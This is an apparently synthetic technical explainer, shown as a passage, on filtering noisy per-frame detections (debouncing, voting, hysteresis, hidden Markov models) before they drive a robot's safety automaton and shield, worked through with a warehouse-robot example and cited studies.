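# Temporal filtering of noisy proposition detections before they drive a safety automaton

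## Why can a single frame's detection not be trusted to drive a safety automaton?

A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that follows a running system step by step and enters a violation state once the system has broken a safety rule. Engineers use these automata to monitor and restrain robots and vehicles. A shield is a runtime component that uses the automaton to block or replace any action after which a violation could not be prevented. At every step, the automaton and the shield both need truth values for statements about the world. When these values come from a camera and a learned detector, some are wrong. Designers therefore put a temporal filter between the detector and the automaton. The filter combines readings from several frames into one steadier truth value.

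For example, a warehouse robot might drive down an aisle at 2 m/s with a camera that takes 20 frames per second, so it covers 10 cm between frames. On each frame, a detector reports whether a person is in the robot's path. It fires on 90% of frames when someone is there (a true positive rate of 0.90) and on 2% when nobody is (a false positive rate of 0.02). This example assumes that errors on different frames are independent, which is optimistic for real detectors.

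### From camera frame to automaton

"Person in path" is a proposition, a statement that is true or false at each step. The labelling function determines which propositions hold. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a map from what really happened (the old state, the action, the new state) to the set of propositions that hold, and points out that a machine in the field has no access to this map. A car at an intersection has to use camera and laser readings, which may be noisy or obstructed, to judge whether a pedestrian is crossing. It therefore has only an estimate of the labelling function. The warehouse robot's estimate is its detector's output.

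Over successive frames, these outputs form a trace. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) treat a trace as a sequence of sets, each containing the propositions that hold at that step. The automaton reads these sets in order and has no access to the images.

Suppose the rule is "after a person has entered the path, do not move fast until an operator resets". The automaton needs three propositions. "Person in path" comes from the detector. "Reset" comes from a button, and "fast" is true whenever the robot's drive command for that step is for full speed; both of these are free of error. Three states are enough:

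| Current state | What the step contains | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | no person in path | Clear |
| Clear | person in path | Person seen |
| Person seen | no reset, not fast | Person seen |
| Person seen | no reset, fast | Violation |
| Person seen | reset | Clear |
| Violation | anything | Violation |

The violation state has no exit because of how safety rules are defined. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as one where every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The paper's automaton has a set of states, a starting state, a transition function δ and a subset F of safe states. When it reads the step σ in state q, it moves to δ(q, σ). A trace satisfies the rule if the automaton never leaves F, which here contains "clear" and "person seen".

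### How a shield is computed

An automaton alone can only report that the robot has broken the rule. To prevent a violation, the shield has to look ahead, which requires a model of what the environment can do. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds shields that tolerate late inputs, but first describes the ordinary computation in three steps.

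The designer first combines the automaton and the environment model into a game, in which each position pairs an automaton state with a model state. At every turn, the environment picks an input (someone walks into the path, or nobody does), and then the robot picks an action. An algorithm next finds the winning region W, the set of positions from which the robot can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. It starts with all the safe positions and repeatedly removes any position where some input leaves the robot with no action that keeps it in the set, until there are none left to remove. The shield allows exactly the actions that lead to a position in W, and the designer chooses a safe replacement in advance for every other action.

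The warehouse robot can always send a slow command, so the "clear" and "person seen" states are both kept. The shield permits every command in "clear" and blocks full speed in "person seen" until the reset.

Looking ahead matters more when an action has consequences that outlast it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds while up to 2 litres per second flow in. Their shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because from 94 litres the tank could be full before the valve may close. The robot would have a similar problem if "fast" referred to its actual speed instead of its commanded speed. A person can step into the path at any moment, and no robot can slow down by 2 m/s within one frame. W would then exclude every position with the robot at full speed, so the shield would never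 let it drive fast. A designer who wants a rule about actual speed has to include the person's distance in the model.

More recent shields use the same construction. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both form a product of an environment model and an automaton that takes the labels of the model's states as input. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system always satisfies its rule, but their proof takes the labels from the true state of the environment. If the labels come from a detector that can err, the proof covers only the trace that the detector reported, which leaves out anyone it missed. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) observe in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that existing shields either assume perfect perception or require a mathematical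 model of how observations arise.

### What one wrong frame does

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that, on a single image, a detector can miss an object, assign it to the wrong class, or get its size wrong. Any of these errors could give the proposition "person in path" the wrong truth value. No ground truth is available at run time to show which frames are wrong.

Error rates of 2% and 10% might be tolerable in ordinary classification, because each mistake affects only one image. They would be nearly tolerable for a rule without memory, such as "never move fast while a person is in the path". A false detection would slow the robot only until the next correct frame. The ride would be jerky, but in an empty aisle the robot would be allowed to drive fast on 98% of frames.

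Because the three-state automaton has memory, the same detector makes it useless. One false detection moves it from "clear" to "person seen", and only the operator can move it back, however many correct frames follow. At 20 frames per second and a false positive rate of 0.02, a false detection occurs every 2.5 seconds on average, by which time the robot has travelled about 5 metres. The chance that it drives down an empty aisle for ten seconds without a false stop is 0.98 to the power 200, or just under 2%. If an operator needs 30 seconds to reach the button, the robot is moving about 8% of the time and needs almost 900 resets in an eight-hour shift, even if no one is ever in its way.

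When this detector fires, the probability that a person is in the path can also be far below its 90% detection rate. Suppose a person is in the path in 1% of frames. In 10,000 frames, the detector fires on 90 of the 100 frames that contain a person and on 198 of the 9,900 that do not, so fewer than a third of its detections are correct.

Li and colleagues study the same failure in reward machines, which are automata that pay out reward for completing a task. Their "Naive" method does what the unfiltered robot does: it takes the detector's yes-or-no answer at each step and advances the automaton accordingly. They note that a mistake about the automaton's state at one step carries over into every later step. In their example a mining robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. It digs at a spot that it rates 60% likely to hold gold, the spot holds iron pyrite, and from then on the automaton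 is in the state for "gold obtained". (Their alternatives keep a probability for each automaton state instead of one hard guess.)

Missed detections cause a different problem, because they can let the robot break a rule without any record of it. Suppose someone darts through the edge of the path and is there for only one frame, and the detector misses them. The automaton stays in "clear" and the robot drives on at full speed. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) traces this to an assumption built into standard monitors, that a proposition is false if it is absent from the trace.

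A missed detection can also produce a false violation. Ferrando and Malvone describe a rover inspecting a simulated nuclear plant under the rule that it must not abort its mission unless there is gamma radiation. In their sample trace, the rover turns back at a step with no gamma reading, and the monitor permanently declares a violation. If radiation had been present but the sensor had missed it, the monitor would have received the same trace and given the same verdict. Their remedy splits each proposition into "known to be true" and "known to be false", so that it can also be "unknown". This helps when engineers know that a sensor cannot observe a proposition, but it does little when a detector wrongly reports "no person" while appearing to work normally.

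*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) calls a verdict trustworthy if, whenever the received trace yields it, every original trace that could have turned into the received one yields it too. A corruption replaces one step of a trace with another, as a false detection or a miss does. Even one possible corruption makes both verdicts on the robot's rule untrustworthy, because a false detection may cause a recorded violation and a miss may hide a real one. The paper also proves that, with no limit on the number of corruptions, any trace can turn into any other of the same length, so the received trace alone shows nothing about the original except its length. A filter must therefore also rely on errors being fairly rare and on people not usually appearing and vanishing within 50 milliseconds.

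*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested a memoryless shield, which estimates the state from the current observation alone and allows actions that are probably safe. In one simulated task, TaxiNet, an aircraft follows a runway centreline by camera. At the setting with the fewest failures, 8.5% of runs failed and the other 91.5% got stuck because the shield blocked every action, so none finished. A shield that updated its estimate with each new observation failed more often (35.5%) but got stuck in only 15.5% of runs, so about half finished. On a pole-balancing task, where one observation is nearly enough to determine the state, all the shields did about equally well. On a grid task with limited fuel, the memoryless shield completed the most runs, about 97%. Using several observations seems to help when single ones are ambiguous, as the warehouse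 detector's are.

Another option is to keep using single frames but act more cautiously on each one. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues had the perception system output a set of possible states, large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability, and allowed only actions that are safe for every state in the set. They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for a taxiing plane. With the probability set to 0.95, the robot could complete more runs than with a shield that assumed perfect perception. At 0.99 and above, it failed even less often but got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs. The extra caution replaced failures with standstills, which are already common for the warehouse robot.

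### Lasting conditions and moments

How much a miss matters depends on the proposition. "Person in path" describes a lasting condition. Someone who walks at 1.4 m/s across a path one metre wide is in it for about 14 frames, and the detector can detect them in any of those frames. If errors are independent, it misses the first frame with probability 0.1 and the first two with probability 0.01, so a miss makes the reaction slightly late.

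"Contact made" and "line crossed" are each true at only one step, so the detector gets one look, and with a true positive rate of 0.90 it misses one such event in ten. Later frames can reveal a missed event only if it has a visible effect. Bollig compares systems in which an observer cannot see an error when it occurs. The observer can still work out that the error happened, but only if what it sees afterwards differs from what it would see in a run without the error. Later frames can show that a robot is on the far side of a line it has crossed, but a robot that has brushed someone's sleeve may leave no visible sign.

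The harm a filter does depends on this difference. Requiring two firings in a row, the simplest run-length rule, lengthens the average time to a false alarm on an empty aisle from 2.5 seconds to a little over two minutes. But the robot then reacts to a real person at least one frame later, after another 10 cm of travel, and the filter removes nearly every event that is visible for only one frame. This is a small drawback for "person in path", but for "contact made" it raises the chance of a miss from 10% to near certainty.

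## How do debouncing, voting and hysteresis work?

The simplest temporal filters count frames. Engineers call the most basic one debouncing, after the contacts of an electric switch, which bounce and briefly connect several times at each press. A counter has only a few possible values, so the filter is itself a small automaton. The designer can connect it in front of the safety automaton and treat the two as one machine.

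### K firings in a row

The K-in-a-row rule reports "person in path" only once the detector has fired on K frames without a gap. It needs one counter, which starts at 0:

1. If the detector fires on this frame, add 1 to the counter, up to a maximum of K. If it does not fire, set the counter back to 0.
2. If the counter stands at K, report "person in path". Otherwise, report "no person in path".

For K = 3, the counter is an automaton with four states. Combining it with the three-state safety automaton gives a machine with at most twelve states.

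*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a hazard analysis of a robot that assists with breast screening, recommends this kind of rule. In one entry, the robot latches a momentary sensor glitch as a fault and stops mid-motion unnecessarily. The suggested remedy is to latch a fault only after it persists over several samples. The analysis grades this hazard "low" and a protective stop that comes too slowly "high", which is a reason to keep K small.

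How small depends on two waiting times: how long an empty aisle goes without a false alarm, and how long a real person goes unreported. The same formula gives both. Let E(K) be the average number of frames until the detector has fired K times in a row, if it fires on each frame with probability p. It must first fire K − 1 times in a row, which takes E(K − 1) frames on average. The next frame either completes the run, with probability p, or sends the counter back to 0, and then the whole wait starts again. Therefore

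E(K) = E(K − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) E(K), or E(K) = (E(K − 1) + 1) / p.

Since E(0) = 0, the wait works out as 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^K, which is the same as

E(K) = (1 − p^K) / ((1 − p) p^K).

On the warehouse robot's empty aisle, p is the false positive rate, 0.02. With K = 3, the mean time between false alarms is 127,550 frames, or about 1.8 hours, compared with 2.5 seconds for the unfiltered detector. An operator would press the reset button four or five times in a shift instead of almost 900.

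When a person is in the path, p is the true positive rate of 0.90, and the mean wait is 3.7 frames, or 186 milliseconds. The robot covers 37 cm in that time. Without a filter it would cover 11 cm before the first detection, so the filter adds about 26 cm of travel.

The trade-off is this favourable because 0.02 shrinks much faster than 0.90 when multiplied by itself. Each extra frame required makes false alarms about 50 times rarer and adds only about one and a half frames to the wait for a real person. The trade-off is much worse with a weaker detector. If the detector fired on only half of the frames that contain a person, three detections in a row would take 14 frames on average, and the robot would travel 1.4 metres in that time.

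Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, describe the same trade-off for the proposition "this robot is faulty". Their monitor predicts each robot's progress on its task and triggers when the measured progress differs too much from the prediction. After K triggers in a row, it changes the robot's label from "healthy" to "suspect", and after a longer run to "fault". If α is the chance of a false trigger at each step, they calculate that requiring K triggers in a row cuts the false alarm rate to roughly α^K and adds at least K − 1 samples of delay. For the warehouse detector, α^K would be 0.02 cubed, or one false alarm in 125,000 frames, which is close to the exact figure.

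Cline and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulation with four robots, three tasks and ten samples per second. The monitor declared a fault 11 samples after one robot's measurements became noisier and, in another run, 8 samples after a robot began to slip. These delays don't isolate the effect of the count, because the monitor also averages its test statistic over 15 samples. The averaging probably also makes the reduction in false alarms smaller than the formula α^K suggests. The formula assumes that successive errors are approximately independent, but two neighbouring averages share 14 of their 15 samples, so one false trigger is likely to be followed by others.

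The rule also has a sharp cut-off for short events. Suppose someone is visible for five frames. The first run of three firings can start on frame 1, with probability 0.9³, or on frame 2 or 3 directly after a miss, with probability 0.1 × 0.9³ each. These add up to 0.875, so the filter misses one such event in eight. It can confirm an event that is visible for only two frames only if a false detection falls on a neighbouring frame (about a 3% chance). Someone who walks across the path is visible for about 14 frames, and the filter misses only about one such crossing in 2,300.

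### Voting over a window

In the five-frame example, many of the failures come from a single miss in the middle. If the detector fires twice, misses once and fires twice more, it has been right on four frames out of five, yet the K-in-a-row rule with K = 3 reports nothing. An M-of-N rule ignores the order of the firings:

1. Store the detector's output for this frame and discard the output from N frames ago.
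2. If at least M of the N stored outputs are firings, report "person in path". Otherwise, report "no person in path".

With M = 3 and N = 5, the chance of at least three firings is 0.991 when a person is present throughout the window and 0.00008 when the window contains no person.

The mean time between false alarms is about 22,400 frames, or 19 minutes, counting each cluster of windows above the limit as one alarm. Windows cluster because they overlap, so the same three false detections can keep several in a row above the limit. Dividing one by 0.00008 gives only about 13,000 frames because it counts each of those windows separately. The table compares the rules on the running example, with the wait for a person starting from an empty record.

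| Rule | Mean time between false alarms | Mean wait to confirm a person | Chance of confirming an event visible for 5 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 2.5 seconds | 1.1 frames (56 ms) | above 0.999 |
| 2 in a row | 2.1 minutes | 2.3 frames (117 ms) | 0.987 |
| 3 in a row | 1.8 hours | 3.7 frames (186 ms) | 0.875 |
| 4 in a row | 3.7 days | 5.2 frames (262 ms) | 0.722 |
| 3 of 5 | 19 minutes | 3.3 frames (167 ms) | 0.991 |

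Voting reacts slightly faster than requiring three in a row and misses far fewer five-frame events, but it produces nearly six times as many false alarms. Whether it is the better choice depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. For the warehouse robot, an operator would have to press the reset button about 25 times a shift.

Voting has a clearer advantage when the detector is weak. With a true positive rate of 0.5, the 3-of-5 rule needs 7.3 frames on average, about half as many as a rule that requires three detections in a row. The 3-of-5 rule still cannot confirm a two-frame event unless false detections add to the count.

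The automaton for a voting rule is larger than a simple counter. It must track which recent frames contained firings, because the count drops when an old firing leaves the window. Four earlier frames can have 16 patterns, so a straightforward 3-of-5 automaton has 16 states. With a 15-frame window, it has 16,384. This is no problem for software that stores 15 bits and a running total, but it matters to a designer who wants to include the filter in the game from which the shield is computed.

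N can be chosen from the time a vehicle has to react. In an older study, *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), Qutub, Geissler and colleagues examined how memory faults in a computer corrupt the output of object detectors. To find which false objects would last long enough to affect a vehicle, they applied a 10-of-15 rule to each pixel of the video, with some allowance for movement. They estimated that a vehicle has about half a second to react to a persistent false target, which is 15 frames at 30 frames per second.

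With the same rule, the warehouse robot would need at least ten frames to confirm anyone and would travel a metre in that time. Even a window this long does not remove every error. In their simulations, permanent faults in the detector's stored weights had about a 3% chance of creating false objects that passed the rule, because a persistent fault can produce the same mistake in many consecutive frames.

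*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes a related filter that groups detections of the same kind of object at nearby positions into a "persistent detection". An operator adjusts four settings for each task: the confidence a detection must reach, how frequently detections must arrive for the object to count as stable, how much history to keep, and how strongly to smooth the position.

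The detector gave tennis balls low confidence scores, so Calvert lowered its minimum confidence from 0.7 to 0.1. Calvert also set the acceptance confidence for persistent detections to 0.1 and the stability frequency to 0.5. The low confidence thresholds let in more false detections. In addition to the filter, the robot guards against these by checking that a ball is within a reachable area before trying to grasp it.

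### Moving averages

Another common filter averages the last N outputs and compares the result with a threshold. If the outputs are only yes or no, this is the same as voting. For example, if a firing counts as 1 and any other frame as 0, the average of five frames is at least 0.6 exactly when at least three of them are firings.

The two rules differ when the detector gives a confidence score. Suppose the detector reports a person when its score is above 0.5, and three consecutive frames score 0.9, 0.45 and 0.9. A counter receives yes, no, yes, and starts again after the second frame. The average score is 0.75, which is still strong evidence of a person. Averaging before applying the threshold preserves the difference between a score just below the threshold and one far below it.

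An exponential moving average does this without storing a window. It keeps one number s and updates it on each frame by the formula

new s = a × (current output) + (1 − a) × (old s),

where a is a weight between 0 and 1. The influence of an old frame fades gradually, whereas in a voting rule it disappears all at once. With a = 0.3 and a threshold of 0.6, three firings in a row take s from 0 to 0.3, 0.51 and then 0.66, so the filter reports a person on the third frame.

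If the detector fires on two frames, misses one and fires on two more, the 3-of-5 rule reports a person on the fourth frame and the exponential average on the fifth. The three-in-a-row rule reports one on the sixth frame at the earliest, and only if the detector fires again. The exponential average is harder to analyze formally because s can take so many values that the filter is no longer a small automaton, unless the designer rounds s to a few levels.

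Filters of this kind have been used for years to process the inputs to temporal-logic monitors. *R2U2* (Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier, 2015) describes a monitor for unmanned aircraft that runs on its own chip. Its signal-processing unit filters signals from the flight computer and turns them into streams of true-or-false propositions. A second unit checks these streams against temporal-logic rules, and a third uses the results to estimate the most likely cause of a problem.

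A later version included moving averages. One proposition compared the number of bad radio packets, averaged over ten samples, with a threshold of 1.5. At five samples per second, that average covers two seconds, which is acceptable for recognising a cyberattack that unfolds over minutes, but the warehouse robot would travel 4 metres in that time.

### Separate rules for switching on and off

The calculations so far have mostly concerned the switch from "no person" to "person". That is the switch that matters for the rule with an operator's reset, because only the operator can undo it. For the simpler rule "never move fast while a person is in the path", the switch back to "no person" matters just as much. If someone stands in the aisle for a minute and the detector misses them on one frame in ten, a filter that switches back at the first miss will release the robot to full speed after half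 a second on average, while the person is still there.

Hysteresis means using a different condition for switching off than for switching on. With frame counts, the filter has two numbers, K_on and K_off, and works as follows:

| Current report | Detector fires | Detector does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| No person | Add 1 to the counter. At K_on, switch to "person" and reset the counter. | Reset the counter to 0. |
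| Person | Reset the counter to 0. | Add 1 to the counter. At K_off, switch to "no person" and reset the counter. |

This automaton has K_on + K_off states. Plain debouncing is the special case in which the two counts are equal.

The run-length formula also applies to switching off, with p now the chance that the detector does not fire. While a person stands in the path, p is 0.1. With K_off = 3, the filter wrongly switches off after 1,110 frames on average, or 56 seconds. With K_off = 5, it does so after about an hour and a half, but it also takes an average of 5.3 frames to switch off once the person has left, which keeps the robot slow for about a quarter of a second longer than necessary. In this example, that delay matters less than a delay in switching on, because every frame added to K_on lets the robot travel further towards someone.

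The same idea works with thresholds. In the exponential average above, two misses in a row take s from 1 to below 0.6. If the filter switches on at 0.6 but switches off only below 0.3, it takes four misses in a row to switch off.

Tourki, Prevel and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation*, measured the effect of using separate frame counts to start and stop warnings in a real device. The device is a shoulder vest with cameras that warns people with vision impairment about obstacles. It starts a warning only after predicting a collision with an object on a minimum number of consecutive frames, and stops the warning only after a minimum number of frames without such a prediction.

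The researchers compared three ways of predicting collisions: the object's distance, the time until contact, and the probability of a collision as calculated by a "risk model". They used 10,000 simulated frames and 30,000 real ones, and tuned each method's parameters for its best performance. An ideal warning begins three seconds before an object comes within a metre of the user and lasts until the object is two metres away. The researchers scored each method by dividing the number of correct warnings by the number of cases in which the device gave a warning or should have given one, counting each object in each frame separately. The table shows this score as a percentage, before and after they added hysteresis.

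| Test data | Risk model | Time to contact | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact object positions | 86.8 → 89.3 | 84.0 → 91.4 | 69.1 → 76.2 |
| Simulated camera, exact object outlines | 73.0 → 72.9 | 75.8 → 77.2 | 68.9 → 72.3 |
| Simulated camera, full system | 66.4 → 66.0 | 60.6 → 64.9 | 57.6 → 58.8 |
| Real camera, hand-drawn object outlines | 28.5 → 59.6 | 48.9 → 54.7 | 36.6 → 48.9 |
| Real camera, full system | 21.4 → 23.6 | 17.9 → 24.9 | 28.2 → 31.4 |

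Thirteen of the 15 scores rose, but the risk model lost a fraction of a point in two of the simulated tests, so Tourki and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe it as a clear improvement for all methods and experiments. The gains already account for the delay, because every late frame lowers the score. But a warning that should start three seconds ahead covers at least 45 frames at the camera's rate of 15 per second, so a few late frames lower it only slightly. The result is weaker evidence for events that last only a few frames.

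The last two rows are the most informative. Hysteresis more than doubled the risk model's score on real camera data with hand-drawn outlines. Without hand-drawn outlines, as the vest would have to work in practice, the three methods gained only 2, 7 and 3 points, and every score stayed below a third.

Tourki and colleagues blame noisy depth measurements, which caused the tracker to split one object into two or swap the identities of two objects. Because frames are counted separately for each object, a swap can interrupt a run of frames or assign it to the wrong object, and changing the required counts cannot fix this. When they also stabilised the tracks with a particle filter and a better method of matching detections to objects, the scores in the last row rose to 67%, 51% and 51%.

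A system can also require a condition to persist before it permits an action. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot that receives an emergency stop command while moving can either try to stop upright or enter a damping mode for the fall. At every control step, two learned estimators estimate whether an upright stop is still possible. The robot attempts one only if both estimators have indicated that it is possible on each of the last K samples, so a single unfavourable sample rules it out. The estimators run continuously, so the K samples are already available when the command arrives and the robot can decide immediately.

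For the warehouse robot, the equivalent is to allow full speed only after three consecutive frames without a firing, and to withdraw permission at the first firing. In hysteresis terms, K_on is 1 and K_off is 3. This works well under the rule without memory, because the robot reacts to a person as quickly as it would without a filter and may still drive fast on 94% of frames in an empty aisle. It does not help under the rule that requires an operator's reset, because the first false detection still moves the automaton to "person seen".

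## How does a hidden Markov model turn detections into the probability of a proposition?

Frame counters don't account for how often people appear, so three detections in a row produce the same report in a busy loading area as in a locked storeroom at night. A hidden Markov model (HMM) includes that frequency. It describes an unseen state, here whether a person is in the path, that changes with fixed probabilities and produces noisy observations. A filter uses the model and the detector's outputs to calculate a belief, the probability that the proposition is true now. The automaton needs a yes or a no, so the designer sets a threshold for the belief.

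### Bayes' rule on a single frame

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give a worked example for one reading. (Their method, Prob-IRM, learns reward machines from noisy traces.) An agent moves around a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor fires with probability 0.99 on a square with coffee (the sensitivity) and stays silent with probability 0.99 on a square without (the specificity). Before the sensor reports anything, the probability of coffee is 2/108, or just under 2%. If the sensor fires, Bayes' rule gives

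P(coffee) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

More than a third of the sensor's detections are false, even though it is right 99% of the time, because squares without coffee are 53 times as common as squares with it. If the sensor detects no coffee, the probability that the square has coffee falls to 0.0002.

The arithmetic is easier with odds. The odds of coffee start at 2 to 106. A firing is 99 times as likely on a coffee square as elsewhere (0.99/0.01), and multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio makes them 198 to 106. For the warehouse robot's detector, a firing multiplies the odds of a person by 0.90/0.02, or 45. A silent frame multiplies them by 0.10/0.98, which is the same as dividing by 9.8.

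Parac and colleagues set the prior probability from how often each proposition occurs in the environment, and apply the rule separately at each step. For the warehouse robot, this would ignore useful evidence from earlier detections, because someone who was in the path 50 milliseconds ago is probably still there, and an aisle that has been quiet for a minute is probably still empty.

### The forward update

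*Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) builds models of this kind from three parts: a distribution for the initial state, a dynamic model of how the state changes, and a measurement model of how each observation depends on the current state. For "person in path", the dynamic model needs two numbers. With an onset probability a of 0.001 per frame, an empty aisle stays empty for 50 seconds on average. With an ending probability e of 0.02 per frame, a person stays for 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, on average. The measurement model consists of the detector's true and false positive rates.

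If b is the belief after the previous frame, the filter updates it in three steps:

1. Predict. Before looking at the new frame, calculate q = (1 − e) × b + a × (1 − b). This is the probability that a person was there and stayed, plus the probability that nobody was there and someone arrived.
2. Weigh by likelihood. If the detector fires, calculate 0.90 × q for "person" and 0.02 × (1 − q) for "no person". If it does not fire, use 0.10 × q and 0.98 × (1 − q).
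3. Normalise. Divide the "person" value by the sum of the two values. The result is the new belief.

After a long period without detections, the belief settles at about 0.0001. The prediction step raises it to 0.0011. If the detector then fires, the values for true and false are 0.0010 and 0.0200, so the new belief is 0.0010/0.0210, or about 0.05. The next firings raise it quickly.

| Detector outputs after a long quiet spell | Belief after the last frame |
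|---|---|
| fires | 0.05 |
| fires, fires | 0.69 |
| fires, fires, fires | 0.99 |
| fires, silent, fires | 0.21 |
| fires, silent, fires, fires | 0.92 |
| fires, fires, silent, fires | 0.91 |
| fires, silent, fires, silent, fires | 0.55 |

After the first firing, the HMM gives a probability of only 0.05 because the silent frames beforehand are evidence that the aisle was empty. Bayes' rule applied to a single frame leaves out that evidence. With these settings, a person is in the path 4.8% of the time, and using 4.8% as the prior for every frame would give a probability of 0.69 after one firing.

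The filter stores only one number, and the work per frame never grows. Särkkä and Svensson contrast this with calculating the joint probability of the whole history of states, which must be redone with every measurement and would eventually become too slow for any computer.

### What the model adds to a counter

After a period without firings, a threshold of 0.5 acts like a counter that requires two firings in a row, and a threshold of 0.95 like one that requires three. The false alarm rates and waiting times are therefore close to those of the two counters. When the firings are uninterrupted, the HMM offers almost no advantage over a counter, which takes far less effort to design.

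The filter and the three-in-a-row counter differ when the evidence is mixed. A single silent frame resets the counter to 0, but after one firing and one silent frame the filter's belief is still 0.005, about 45 times its quiet level. If the detector fires twice, misses once and fires twice more, the belief passes 0.95 on the fifth frame, while the three-in-a-row rule needs at least six frames. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 lets the filter report the person on the fourth frame, as the 3-of-5 rule does, but produces about three times as many false alarms.

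An HMM can also use the detector's confidence scores directly. *Multi-Object Tracking and Identification over Sets* (2016) describes a tracker that uses different score distributions for true and false detections. For a score c between 0 and 1, the probability density is 2c if the object is real and 2(1 − c) if it is not. The likelihood ratio is c/(1 − c), so a score of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, a score of 0.5 leaves them unchanged, and a score of 0.45 multiplies them by 0.82. Together, the scores of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.9 from the moving-average example multiply the odds by 66. These densities are a modelling choice, and a designer would need to check them against labelled frames from the actual detector, because a detector that often gives false objects a score of 0.9 would make the filter's probabilities far too high.

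The onset probability a can vary by location. If people appear ten times as often near a doorway, a is 0.01 there, and two firings in a row raise the belief to 0.96. A single threshold of 0.95 then requires two firings near the door and three elsewhere, so K does not have to be set separately for each location.

Missing frames need no special rule either. If the camera drops a frame, the filter runs the prediction step and skips the other two. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, apply similar reasoning to a monitor that loses messages. In their example, a Mars rover is due to receive a message from ground control every 30 minutes. If one fails to arrive while the rover is acting autonomously, the monitor keeps every possible message, weighted by its probability: 0.9 for a routine ping, 0.05 for an order to go to maximum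 speed, 0.03 for an order to stop, and 0.02 for an order to slow down. A frame counter has to treat a dropped frame as either a firing or a silence, and either choice may be wrong.

Hysteresis is as useful with beliefs as it is with frame counts, because a single threshold can release the robot too early. While the detector keeps firing, the belief stays just below 1. Successive silent frames then lower it to 0.83, 0.31, 0.04 and 0.005. With a single threshold of 0.5, two misses in a row would release the robot to full speed, which would happen every 5.5 seconds on average while someone stands in the aisle. If the robot may speed up only when the belief is below 0.01, it takes four misses in a row, which happen about once in nine minutes.

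### Choosing the threshold from costs

A counter gives no principled way to choose K, but a probability can be weighed against costs. Suppose the belief is b. If the filter reports "person", it is wrong with probability 1 − b, and the expected cost is (1 − b) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. If it reports "no person", the expected cost is b × C_miss. Reporting "person" is cheaper when

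b > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 100 times worse, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.01. The first detection after a quiet period already raises the belief to 0.05, so the robot reacts to every isolated detection, as it would without a filter. The same happens whenever a miss is more than about 20 times worse. If a miss is about 9,000 times worse, even the quiet level of 0.0001 is above the threshold, and the robot may never drive fast.

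The formula would justify a threshold as high as 0.95 only if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. Hardly anyone would accept that ratio for a robot that can run into people. Requiring the detector to fire three times in a row is nearly equivalent to using that threshold, even though it looks like a sensible design.

The conflict arises because the formula applies the full penalty for a miss whenever the filter gives the wrong answer on one frame, as if there were no later frames. The filter can still report the person on the next frame, after 10 cm of travel, when the belief will have risen to 0.69 or fallen to 0.005. The choice is therefore between reacting now and reacting slightly later with much better evidence. Waiting another frame adds little risk if the person is 5 metres away, but at half a metre it may determine whether the robot hits them.

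The consequences of a false alarm also depend on the automaton, so the same belief can justify slowing down under the rule without memory but not under the rule with an operator's reset.

### Using later frames

All these beliefs use only the current and earlier frames. Särkkä and Svensson distinguish three kinds of estimate. Filtering estimates the current state from the measurements so far, prediction estimates a future state from the same measurements, and smoothing estimates a past state using later measurements as well.

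Smoothing uses later frames to separate a real arrival from a false detection on a frame where the filter could not. When the detector first fires after a quiet spell, the filtered probability that a person is in the path is 0.05. The smoothed probability for that same frame is 0.98 if the detector also fires on the next five frames, and 0.001 if it is silent on all five.

A fixed-lag smoother does this continuously, always reporting on the frame a set number of steps ago. With a lag of five frames, each report arrives 250 milliseconds late, and the robot has moved half a metre in the meantime. This does not help a shield that has to stop the robot, because the ordinary filter has also used those five frames by then. After three firings in a row, the filter's belief about the present is already 0.99. Smoothing helps when the question is about the past, such as whether a person entered the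 path before or after the operator pressed the reset button.

Whole-sequence decoding finds the most probable history of states for an entire recording. The usual method, the Viterbi algorithm, moves through the frames in order and, at each one, stores the most probable history ending in each state. At the last frame, it picks the more probable of the two histories and traces it back to the beginning.

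For the warehouse robot, two firings in a row with silence on both sides decode as two false detections, because that history is about 25 times as probable as a person who came and went within two frames. On the second firing, the filter's belief that a person was present was still 0.69, because the silent frames that followed had not yet arrived. Three firings in a row decode as a person, by a margin of less than two to one. The decoded history can change with each new frame and is final only when the recording ends. Engineers can use it to analyse an incident or label recorded data, but not to trigger an immediate reaction.

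### How long a state lasts

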